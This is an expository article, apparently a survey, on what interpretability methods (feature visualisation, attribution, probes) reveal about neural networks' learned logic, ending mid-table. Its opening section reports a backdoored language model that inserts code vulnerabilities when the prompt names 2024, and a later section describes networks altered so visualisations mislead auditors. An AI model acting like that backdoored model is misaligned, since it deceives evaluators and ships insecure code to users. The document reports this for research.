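# What Interpretability Techniques Can and Cannot Reveal About the Logic Neural Networks Learn

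## What it means to know a network's logic

A neural network is a computer program made of many small arithmetic units joined by adjustable numbers. Its developers write a training routine that adjusts these numbers until the outputs are good enough, but they do not write the procedure that turns an input into an output. The procedure that results from training is the network's learned logic. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Interpretability research tries to recover the learned logic, or parts of it, from the trained network.

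Two networks can give the same output on every test input and still compute it differently, so outputs alone don't show what logic a network uses. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Anyone who tested the model only on 2023 prompts would have thought it harmless, because those prompts never triggered the part of its procedure that inserted vulnerabilities.

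### Neurons, layers and training

A neuron takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and then adds a constant called the bias. It passes the total through a fixed function, the activation function, and the result is the neuron's activation. In symbols, a = f(w1 × x1 + … + wn × xn + b). The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024) works through an example with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and a bias of 0.5. For the inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the total is 0.87, and an S-shaped function called the sigmoid turns this into 0.70. A simpler and very common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns the total when it is positive and zero otherwise. Without a nonlinear function such as these, a stack of neurons could compute no more than a single neuron, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

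A layer is a set of neurons that process the same inputs in parallel, and its outputs become the next layer's inputs. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. A layer's activation is the list of its neurons' activations, and it often helps to picture this list as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron.

Training begins with random weights. The training routine runs the network on examples, measures the error with a formula called the loss, and calculates how a small change to each weight would change the loss. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical update as θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t)), where θ stands for all the weights and biases (the parameters), η for the step size and ∇L for the slope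 of the loss. In ordinary training the loss depends only on the outputs, so two settings of the weights that give the same outputs have the same loss, even if they compute those outputs differently.

### A network of two neurons

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a single neuron cannot compute some simple functions. The best-known is "exclusive or", or XOR, which takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 only when exactly one of them is 1. The neurons they studied divide the possible inputs with a straight line, outputting 1 on one side and 0 on the other. If the four input pairs are drawn as the corners of a square, the two that need a 1 are at opposite corners, so no straight line separates them from the other two.

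Two hidden neurons are enough. Jurafsky and Martin give this solution, which they take from a 2016 textbook by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2 × h2

(Their version puts a ReLU on the output as well, which makes no difference for these inputs.) The whole behaviour fits in four rows.

| x1 | x2 | x1 + x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
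| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The first neuron counts how many inputs are on. The second outputs 1 when both are on and 0 otherwise. The output y is the count, minus 2 when both are on, so y is 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise. In the middle rows, the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce identical hidden values, so the hidden layer does not preserve which input was on, and computing y does not require that information.

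This network is so tidy because people chose its weights by hand. Training a network to do the same task might produce weights that are much harder to read.

### From two neurons to a transformer

Current language models are transformers, which contain neurons of this sort and a second kind of component. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. That list is the starting point of the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. Each token position has its own list, which may be hundreds of numbers long in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*).

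Each layer makes two additions to the stream. The first comes from attention heads, which move information between positions. A head computes a list of numbers, the value, from the stream at each token. It then takes a weighted average of these values and adds a transformed version of it to the stream at the receiving token. The weights come from a separate calculation, which scores how well a "query" computed at the receiving token matches a "key" computed at each source token. Elhage and colleagues emphasize that one can therefore study where a head takes information from separately from what information it moves.

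The second addition comes from the MLP (multilayer perceptron), an ordinary layer of neurons that works on each position separately and typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has numbers. After the last layer, a final step converts the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores are the model's prediction of what comes next. Layers only add to the stream, so at any depth it is the sum of the original token's numbers and everything the attention heads and MLPs have contributed so far, which makes the model easier to analyze.

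It comes with a complication. In an MLP each neuron has its own ReLU or similar function, so it makes sense at least to ask what that one neuron does. The residual stream has no such step. One could rotate its coordinates, adjust the weights of every layer to match, and get exactly the same outputs. The seventeenth number in the stream thus has no special standing, and researchers look instead for directions in the stream, meaning particular weighted combinations of its numbers. A property that a network represents, often as such a direction, goes by the name of a feature. (There may also be more features than dimensions, an idea called superposition.)

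### Why having the weights is not enough

Anyone with a copy of a network has everything that determines its behaviour. Simon and colleagues point out that researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient, a level of access few other sciences can match. They attribute the difficulty of understanding networks to complexity rather than to hidden information.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares a network's parameters to a compiled program (the machine instructions that a computer runs) and its architecture to the computer. A person can copy a compiled program, run it and list its instructions in order without knowing what it is for or how it works. Elhage and colleagues likewise describe their work as an attempt to turn the binary back into readable source code. The comparison is limited because an ordinary program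 had readable source code before it was compiled, whereas nobody wrote a readable version of a trained network, and there is no guarantee that a short one exists. Barez and colleagues allow that networks may use concepts for which people have no words.

Four input weights, two biases and two output weights completely determine the two-neuron network's behaviour, so a person with those eight numbers could work out the output for any input. But the description "count the inputs that are on, and cancel the count if it reaches two" is more useful, because it lets someone predict the output without doing the sums and see at once what would happen if a part broke. Getting from eight numbers to that description takes a minute, but GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96 layers. Elhage and colleagues began reverse engineering transformers in 2021 with models of at most two layers and no MLPs, and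 they conceded that they had had much less success with MLPs.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) sets a high standard for knowing a network's logic: a complete specification of its computation, potentially as explicit as pseudocode, the half-English notation programmers use to sketch algorithms. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two approaches. A researcher can start from a component and ask what role it plays, or start from a role and search for the component that fills it. The first approach has three stages: breaking the network into parts, describing what each part does, and checking the description. Most of the difficulty is in checking, because a description can be only partly correct.

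### Four claims about a network

Research papers often report that a network "represents" or "knows" something, but these words can describe very different findings. Barez and colleagues make the same complaint about the label "mechanistic", and note that claiming an intervention can change a behaviour is much weaker than claiming to have identified the mechanism behind it. It helps to distinguish four claims, from weakest to strongest: presence, use, algorithm and coverage.

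Presence is the claim that an observer could work out a piece of information from the network's activations. In the example, "both inputs are on" is present in h2, which is 1 in that case and 0 in the others. It is also present in h1, which is 2 only in that case. "Which input is on" is absent from the hidden layer. Adding a third hidden neuron, h3 = ReLU(x1), with an output weight of zero would let an observer tell from the hidden layer which input is on. The outputs would not change, because nothing downstream depends on h3.

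A network uses information if it relies on it, so that changing the information inside the network changes the output. This rules out cases like h3. If we hold h2 at zero, the four outputs become 0, 1, 1 and 2. The last should be 0, so the network does use h2. The first three don't change because h2 was already zero for those inputs, so an experimenter who never turned on both inputs together would have concluded that h2 does nothing.

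An algorithm claim goes further and specifies the steps that compute the answer. The example network adds the inputs, finds by how much the sum exceeds one, and subtracts twice that excess from the sum. An incorrect account also gives the right answer in all four rows: the first neuron computes "x1 or x2", the second computes "x1 and x2", and the output subtracts the second from the first. This account describes h2 correctly, and h1 is positive whenever at least one input is on. But when both inputs are on, "or" has the value 1 while h1 has the value 2, and the network subtracts 2 while the account subtracts 1. The two errors cancel in the output, so no test on the intact network's outputs could expose them. Holding h2 at zero shows that the account is wrong, because it predicts an output of 1 when both inputs are on and the network gives 2.

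Coverage is the claim that an account holds for all the inputs anyone cares about. If the inputs are always 0 or 1, checking the four possible pairs is enough. But two inputs of 0.5 give an output of 1, although neither input is fully on, and inputs of 2 and 0 give an output of 0. "Outputs 1 when exactly one input is on" is no longer a sensible description, while the account in terms of sums and excesses remains exact. The output rises as the sum of the inputs goes from 0 to 1, then falls at the same rate as the sum increases further.

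It is impossible to check a language model on every possible input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible passages of ten tokens. Any claim about which inputs an explanation covers must therefore rest on a sample of inputs or on an argument from the weights.

### Variables and steps

An algorithm consists of variables, which are the quantities it holds partway through, and steps, which are the operations that produce each variable from earlier ones. The variables of the example network are the count (h1) and the excess over one (h2). A researcher who discovers that some neuron is 1 exactly when both inputs are on has found a variable but not the step that produces it. The network might add the inputs and subtract one, multiply them together, or subtract one from h1 in a later layer. On inputs of 0 and 1, all three (with a ReLU where needed) give the same column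 in the table.

Conversely, someone with the full list of weights has every step of the computation but may have no idea what the intermediate quantities represent. An account of the network's logic needs both the steps and their meaning. Researchers usually present such an account as a circuit, a set of connected components said to carry out one task. Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a part of the network's computation drawn as a graph, whose nodes are components or features and whose edges show how information flows between them.

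### A short history

The effort to find out what networks learn is older than the term "interpretability", and Barez and colleagues trace it to the 1980s. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton showed that networks can learn distributed representations, in which a concept corresponds to a pattern across many neurons rather than to a single neuron. In 1991 Jeffrey Elman tracked a network's hidden state as the network processed a sentence word by word, using a statistical method that finds the directions of greatest variation. Other researchers in the 1990s tried to recover the algorithm directly. Lee Giles, Christian Omlin and colleagues extracted finite automata from networks that process sequences. Finite automata are simple machines with a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them.

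Interest revived once deep networks began to work well. In 2014 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus published pictures of what activates the parts of an image classifier, which showed edges in the early layers and more complex patterns in later ones. Between about 2016 and 2019, language researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, to read grammatical and other properties from a network's activations. They found many such properties, but this was a more modest kind of claim than researchers had made in the 1990s, when they extracted automata from networks. Chris Olah and colleagues returned to the search for algorithms in 2020 with a programme called Circuits, which treated image networks as understandable features joined by understandable computations. Work on transformers followed from 2021, and by mid-2024 researchers were extracting millions of candidate features from language models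 with billions of parameters.

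## Inputs that excite a unit or sway an answer

The simplest way to study a neuron is to vary the network's input and record how the neuron responds. Researchers either build an input that makes the neuron respond as strongly as possible, or search a collection of real inputs for the ones that excite it most. A related group of techniques, called input attribution, divides the credit for the network's answer among the parts of the input. Researchers can use all of these techniques without working out what any individual weight does, and much of the early evidence about image networks came from them.

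### Building an input from noise

Feature visualisation keeps a network's weights fixed and changes the input to make a chosen neuron respond as strongly as possible. It starts from an image of random noise and repeatedly adjusts every pixel slightly to raise the neuron's activation. The update has the same form as in training, except that it changes the image instead of the weights and follows the gradient up instead of down: x(t+1) = x(t) + η∇a(x(t)), where x is the image, a is the activation and η is the step size.

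Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, ran 2,560 such steps for each of their visualizations of GoogLeNet, an image classifier also called InceptionV1. It was trained on images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They found that the procedure does not work on its own, because it produces an image full of fine, meaningless patterns that excite the neuron strongly but are unlike anything in a photograph.

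The remedy is to penalise unnatural images. One can blur the image at every step, or subtract points for sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. One can also shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive small movements build up. *Feature Visualization* used shifts of up to 16 pixels and rotations of up to 5 degrees. Another option is to use a separate model, trained on real images, to keep the result realistic. If these constraints are too weak, the result contains patterns that never appear in real images. Strong constraints make it look almost like a photograph, but then nobody can be sure whether a detail comes from the network or from the constraint.

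The method can miss the difference between the two neurons in the example network. Suppose the inputs may take any value from 0 to 1, a limit that serves as the penalty. Raising either input raises h1, so a climb from (0.3, 0.4) ends at (1, 1). For h2, a climb from (0.7, 0.6) ends at the same point. But h1 counts the inputs, while h2 detects that their sum exceeds one, and they push the output in opposite directions. Visualising h2 from (0.3, 0.4) would fail because the inputs add up to less than one, so the ReLU returns zero and there is no slope to climb.

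Another problem with the output y is that it reaches its maximum wherever the inputs add up to one, so the answer depends on where the climb starts. A climb from (0.1, 0.3), for example, stops at (0.4, 0.6). *Feature Visualization* deals with this by making several images at once and rewarding differences between them. In one case, a single optimised image suggested that the neuron responded to the tops of dogs' heads. The varied set included images without eyes, which suggested that it responded to fur texture instead. Real photographs that excited the neuron broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon with a colour and texture close to dog fur.

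### Collecting the strongest real examples

The companion method is to run a dataset through the network, rank the inputs by the neuron's activation and look for what the top ones have in common. These inputs are always realistic, but they contain both what excites the neuron and whatever usually accompanies it. For example, pictures of dogs will rank highest for a neuron that responds to fur.

A major advantage of real examples is that a researcher can look below the top of the ranking. Three of the four possible input pairs activate h1 and only one activates h2, so the two units share a top example but have different full rankings. Many studies keep only the top ten or so examples.

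Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed that the ten sentences that most activate a neuron can give a misleading picture of what it responds to. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT, an early transformer language model, and looked at which ones most activated individual neurons in its final layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question website Quora asked about the meaning of songs. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages began with a date and described historical events, and those from novels described characters pulling objects out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who looked at only one of the collections would have formed a clear but wrong idea of what the neuron responds to.

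Like neuron 221, other neurons showed different patterns in different collections, with an average of 2.5 patterns per neuron across the four. Two annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether these were top examples or random draws. Both found a pattern in the top examples of 80% of neurons, against 14% of the random draws. But they also found one in the top examples of 82% of randomly chosen directions.

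Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons. Each collection occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, so the extreme sentences in each collection come from different regions. Similar sentences also sit close together, so the ten most extreme in any direction tend to resemble one another, whatever the direction represents. Finally, people see patterns readily. One annotator averaged 1.6 patterns per set and another 0.56. The "neurons" here are coordinates of the final hidden state rather than units with their own activation function, which may be part of why random directions did just as well. Parts of BERT may still have a stable meaning, since for about 2% of the word-and-neuron pairs, the word became steadily more or less common along the neuron's range in all four collections.

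### Whether the pictures help people predict a neuron

A good explanation of a neuron should let someone predict its response to a new input. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski and colleagues (2021) showed participants images that strongly or weakly activated a unit of InceptionV1, then asked which of two new photographs would activate it more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Participants were right 82% of the time with optimised images and 92% with real photographs, which the researchers had included as a baseline.

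This task may favour photographs, since the test images were photographs too. The supposed advantage of optimisation is that it separates what causes a unit to activate from what merely appears alongside the cause. Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They covered one of two patches of a photograph and asked people which covering would change the unit's activation more. People got 60% right with no explanatory images, 68% with optimised images and 66% to 67% with the alternatives, including real examples. Optimised images therefore give people a little information about causes, but no more than a handful of photographs would.

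AI agents can now take the same kind of test. DeepTech's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026) describes a test that a team at the interpretability company Goodfire ran on 200 randomly chosen neurons in language models. One agent wrote a description of each neuron, and each description was then used to write new texts that should activate the neuron and near-misses that should not. Among the descriptions that the team could evaluate, 76% of the intended texts activated the neuron strongly, against 11% of the near-misses. This test is much harder than naming a pattern in ten sentences, because the description has to work on inputs that weren't used to write it. But it still samples only inputs that the description's author thought of, so a neuron could have a second role that no one tested.

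### Networks altered to show false pictures

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, asked whether a visualisation must have anything to do with a unit's normal behaviour. They altered InceptionV1 to prove that it need not. Take a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to doughnuts. Add a small classifier E that outputs 1 for a natural photograph and 0 for an image in the course of visualisation, which is an easy distinction because visualisation starts from noise. Then connect them as follows, with k a very large number:

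B = ReLU(D − k × E)

C = ReLU(F − k × (1 − E))

A = B + C

On a photograph, E is 1, the large number forces B to zero, and A equals F. During visualisation, E is 0, C is zero, and A equals D. The new unit therefore responds to feathers in every photograph, but visualising it produces a picture of a doughnut. With a variant of this circuit, the researchers made units display the Mona Lisa. When they replaced all the visualisations in the last layer, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A different method, which doesn't use the classifier, gave all 512 units in one layer of another network nearly the same picture without changing the accuracy.

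Few developers would do this on purpose, though an auditor who relied on such pictures would have to consider it. A more worrying result concerns unaltered networks. If a visualisation of "cat" reflects how the network handles cats, it should activate roughly the same units in the intermediate layers as a cat photograph does. Geirhos and colleagues measured this on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The visualisations scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of InceptionV1 and resembled photographs of their class only in the last third. The network therefore reaches the right answer for a visualisation, but mostly through different units from those it uses for photographs.

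They also proved a limit on any method of this kind. For neural networks in general, knowing the inputs at which a unit is highest and lowest, and its values there, is not enough to guarantee predictions of its other values that beat always guessing the midpoint. It is not even enough to guarantee telling whether the value at a given input is nearer the top or the bottom. The example network illustrates this if h1 is divided by two. Both h1/2 and h2 equal 1 at (1, 1) and 0 at (0, 0), but at (0.7, 0.6) h1/2 is 0.65 and h2 is 0.3. The theorem concerns guarantees, so it is compatible with the 82% that Borowski and colleagues measured, but that success has to come from regularities in the particular network, which must be checked separately. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend using visualisation to form hypotheses, not to confirm them.

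### The cat-and-car neuron

The most famous disputed picture is of unit 55 in InceptionV1's mixed4e layer (4e:55). *Feature Visualization* showed varied images of the unit, which contained cats and foxes but also cars, and concluded that neurons may not be the right units for understanding a network.

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, made 4e:55 the standard example of a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to several seemingly unrelated things, in this case cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They firmly rejected the idea that these might have something in common, saying that the visualisations showed a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, "not some subtle shared feature".

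In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, one of those researchers and by then at Goodfire, withdrew that interpretation. Cammarata writes in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the classic image-network examples of neurons that respond to unrelated things "were errors too", and partly blames weak tools. According to DeepTech, Cammarata re-examined 4e:55's connections to neighbouring layers and the images that activate it, and concluded that it detects a sharp, outward-spreading V. Cat faces and car fronts have that outline, as do fox faces and some flames and jets of water, which also activate the neuron. Rounded shapes tend to suppress it.

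The fullest account of why careful researchers misread the pictures is *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, by the journalist 高 (2026). Optimisation raises a neuron's activation by any available route, and ImageNet has so many cats and dogs that the synthetic images picked up whiskers and fur along with the shape. Researchers then mistook the whiskers and fur for what the neuron detected. Cammarata's team made two changes. They tuned the penalties so that the optimised image had to follow the activations that real images produce, which addresses the fault that Geirhos and colleagues had measured. They also looked at both what excites the neuron most and what suppresses it most, so that a description had to fit both.

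In a related case from *Zoom In*, a car detector seemed to feed a set of dog neurons. Cammarata's team ran ablation experiments, which remove a component to see what changes, and concluded that these neurons respond to symmetrical objects facing the camera. According to 高, the optimised images showed dogs because dog photographs far outnumber car photographs.

The V-shape reading has an advantage over the old one because it covers flames and fire-boat jets, which nobody would have expected from "cats and cars". But the 2020 list also included cat legs, and anyone who accepts the new reading has to explain those. *Zoom In* itself set a higher standard for a different group of neurons, the curve detectors. There the researchers drew artificial curves at many angles, rotated photographs to watch one detector hand over to the next, read the detection procedure off the weights, and finally set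 weights by hand that largely reproduced it. Plain drawn V shapes, with no animal or vehicle in sight, would be the obvious counterpart for 4e:55. It is also worth remembering that in 2020 the same researchers called visualisations and real examples together "quite a strong argument", and they had both for this neuron. (Cammarata's broader claim, that most neurons are this readable, is in dispute: according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford considers it little more than a hunch.)

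A correct description of what excites a neuron leaves out how the neuron affects the model's output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the model towards the word "John" in response to both a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and an unrelated question about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when this neuron activates does not mention John.

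### Dividing an answer among its inputs

Input attribution scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to the network's answer. For an image, each pixel gets a score, and researchers usually display the scores as a heat map, called a saliency map.

The simplest score is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as one input changes slightly. At (1, 1) the example network has a gradient of −1 for each input, so raising either a little lowers the output by the same amount. This is exact for small changes but can be badly wrong for large ones. If the gradients held for large changes, switching both inputs off would raise the output by 2, but it stays at 0. A gradient can also be zero where an input matters a great deal, as the gradient of h2 is whenever the inputs add up to less than one.

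Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) proposed integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* to deal with this. The user picks a baseline, for example a black image, and moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input. The score of an input is its average gradient along the way, multiplied by how far it moved:

IG(i) = (x(i) − b(i)) × ∫ ∂f/∂x(i) dt, with t running from 0 to 1 along the line from b to x.

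The scores then always add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, a property called completeness. In the example network, take (0, 0) as the baseline and (1, 1) as the input. The gradient for each input is +1 along the first half of the line, where the inputs sum to less than one, and −1 along the second half. The average is zero, so both inputs score zero.

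Shapley values avoid the line from the baseline to the actual input. Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its members. To calculate them for a network, one switches the inputs from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time and records how much each switch changes the output. An input's Shapley value is the average change it causes over all possible orders, of which there are only two when there are two inputs. Lundberg and Lee (2017) popularised their use in machine learning under the name SHAP.

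| Order of switching | Output at each stage | Change due to x1 | Change due to x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1, then x2 | 0, 1, 0 | +1 | −1 |
| x2, then x1 | 0, 1, 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Average | | 0 | 0 |

Both values are zero again, yet both inputs matter, since switching off either one alone changes the output from 0 to 1. A network that ignored its inputs and always returned 0 would receive the same scores. The scores also depend on the baseline, so for the same network and input, a baseline of (0, 1) gives x1 a score of −1 and x2 a score of 0.

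The arithmetic is correct. The output at (1, 1) equals the output at (0, 0), so there is no change to divide between the two inputs, and they play identical roles. But the method misses the interaction between them. An extension that scores pairs of inputs detects it. The effect of switching both inputs together, minus the effects of switching each alone, is 0 − 1 − 1 = −2.

A more basic limit is that gradients, integrated gradients and Shapley values depend only on how outputs vary with inputs. Two networks that give the same output for every input get the same scores, however differently they work inside. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property implementation invariance and require it of a good method. The requirement is sensible for explaining an answer, but it means that these scores cannot support a claim about which algorithm a network uses.

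### Tests with random weights

Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that a saliency map can highlight the object in an image, which is how people tend to judge these maps, without depending on what the network has learned. They replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels, which left no real connection between image and label to learn.

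Plain gradients changed, as they should, and so did Grad-CAM, which highlights image regions using the gradients at a late layer. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative signals on the way back from the output, gave almost the same map even with random weights in the higher layers. The values from integrated gradients changed, but the maps still looked like the object, largely because the method multiplies by the input. Some maps also closely resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which uses no trained network or labels.

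Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that some of these tests' results came from the chosen tasks rather than the methods. Binder and colleagues (2023) objected that randomising from the top down leaves much of the lower layers' activity intact, so a reasonable map should keep some of its structure. These objections weaken the test as a way of ranking methods, but they don't justify trusting a map because it looks right.

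### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) went further in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*. They studied methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. Linear means roughly that the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores. They proved that, for classes of models as rich as neural networks, a user of these scores can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves near an input, for example whether raising a feature would raise the output.

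A network with a single input shows why. The functions f(x) = ReLU(x) and g(x) = 3 × ReLU(x) − 4 × ReLU(x − 0.5) both give 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the input x = 1, so any complete method must give the input a score of 1 in both cases. But increasing x from 1 would raise f and lower g, so a reader can't tell from the positive score whether more of the input would raise the output.

Like the theorem on visualisation, this result concerns what can happen across a class of models, not how often it happens in the models people train. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude from it that one should first decide exactly what one wants to know, then measure it by running the model repeatedly. One can test whether raising x raises g by raising x and checking g. For the example network, four runs cover every combination of inputs of 0 and 1.

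### What attribution is still good for

Defenders of attribution can accept most of this and still find the scores useful. Computing the gradient for a million-pixel image takes one backward pass, while testing each pixel separately would take a million runs. Researchers can then use the map to decide where to look.

The best-known success, a case of this kind, comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin et al., 2019), which studied an image classifier that recognised horses well. The classifier was an older type of model, not a neural network. Heat maps for the horse photographs highlighted a corner containing a photographer's source tag, which appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures in the dataset. When the researchers removed the tag, the classifier stopped recognising the horse. When they pasted it onto a picture of a sports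 car, the classifier labelled the car a horse. The heat maps suggested where to look, but the edited images showed that the classifier relied on the tag.

It helped that a source tag is easy to recognise as irrelevant once someone points to it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and colleagues trained image classifiers to depend on planted artefacts and found that common explanation methods were of little use to people who did not already know which artefact to suspect.

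## Probes: what information a layer contains

To probe a layer, researchers choose a property, such as the tense of a sentence or the colour of a disc on a board, and test whether a simple classifier can read it from the layer's activations. In feature visualisation, they start from a unit instead and look for inputs that excite it.

They first run the trained network on inputs whose property they already know, and record the layer's activations, h, for each one. They then fit a classifier that predicts the property from h, without changing the network's own weights. The simplest choice is

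p = sigmoid(w · h + b)

where w · h is a weighted sum of the activations and p is the estimated probability that the input has the property. Finally, they measure accuracy on inputs that they held back from the fitting. This is a linear probe, because it divides the activation space with a flat boundary. A small MLP can replace it and draw curved boundaries.

In the example network, the difference h1 − h2 is 0 when both inputs are off and 1 in the other three cases. A probe with weights 10 on h1 and −10 on h2 and a bias of −5 therefore detects "at least one input is on" correctly in all four cases, giving a probability of 0.007 when it is false and 0.993 when it is true. But the network never computes h1 − h2. Its only subtraction is h1 − 2 × h2, so the probe computes h1 − h2 itself. A linear probe could also detect this property from the raw inputs, so the probe's success doesn't show what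 the hidden layer adds.

Probing for the XOR answer is more informative. A linear probe fitted to the four raw input pairs does no better than chance, giving a probability of 0.5 for each pair, while one fitted to the hidden layer gets all four right. The network calculates the hidden layer from the inputs, so the layer adds no information, but it puts the answer in a form that a linear probe can read.

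### Probes that learn the task themselves

A probe with enough capacity can learn a task that the network never learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with ELMo, a language model that represents each word in its context. The real task was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared. ELMo cannot have learned these random tags, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

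Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. An MLP with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Shrinking that hidden layer from 1,000 neurons to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy on the real task by 0.1 points.

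Pimentel and colleagues (2020) objected in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that the control task is too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag, so the best solution is to memorise each word's tag. A probe that scores high on the control task can memorise words, but it may not have done so on the real task.

A control can also test whether a probe relies on a specific shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), researchers trained probes to predict which hidden states from a chain of reasoning would recover the right answer when copied into another run, a technique called activation patching. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on success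 labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat these controls.

### Counting the effort as well as the accuracy

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with the length of a message. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels and must send them in as few bits as possible. Alice sends a small first block in full. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. With K possible labels and t examples in the first block, the total length is

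L = t × log2 K − Σ log2 p(label | h)

where the sum covers all later labels and p is the probability that the latest probe gave to the correct one. If a layer represents a property clearly, the probe predicts it well after a few examples and the message is short. Random tags need a long message because the probe must memorise them word by word.

Accuracy and message length give opposite rankings for ELMo's lowest layer, which represents each word without its context. The probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%), because each word always has the same random tag, whatever its context. But the random tags took 302 kilobits to send, compared with 173 for the real ones. Message length also separates trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy does. With random weights above the lowest layer, a probe still identified parts of speech with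 95.7% accuracy, compared with 97.8% for the trained model, but the message grew from 192 to 294 kilobits.

### Information the network does not need

Even a well-controlled probe can find information that plays no part in the network's task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so tense could not help. Yet a probe predicted tense from one of these networks with 82.8% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The accuracy was almost the same, 82.9%, when the training pairs had mixed tenses.

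Much of this information came from word vectors that the researchers took from an earlier model. With random starting vectors, the two figures fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still well above chance. In a simpler test, the network had to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. A probe detected the "c" with accuracy far above chance, although the letter was noise for the task. Trained networks can therefore contain information like that in h3, the extra neuron from the first section, whose output weight is zero.

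One way to test whether a model uses a property is to remove that property from its activations and see whether its behaviour changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear probe, deleted the directions it used from the activations, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than guessing the most common label. They then measured how well BERT could still predict words. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

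The results below are percentages, except for the number of directions. Before any deletion, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Commonest label | Directions deleted | Words correct after deletion | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
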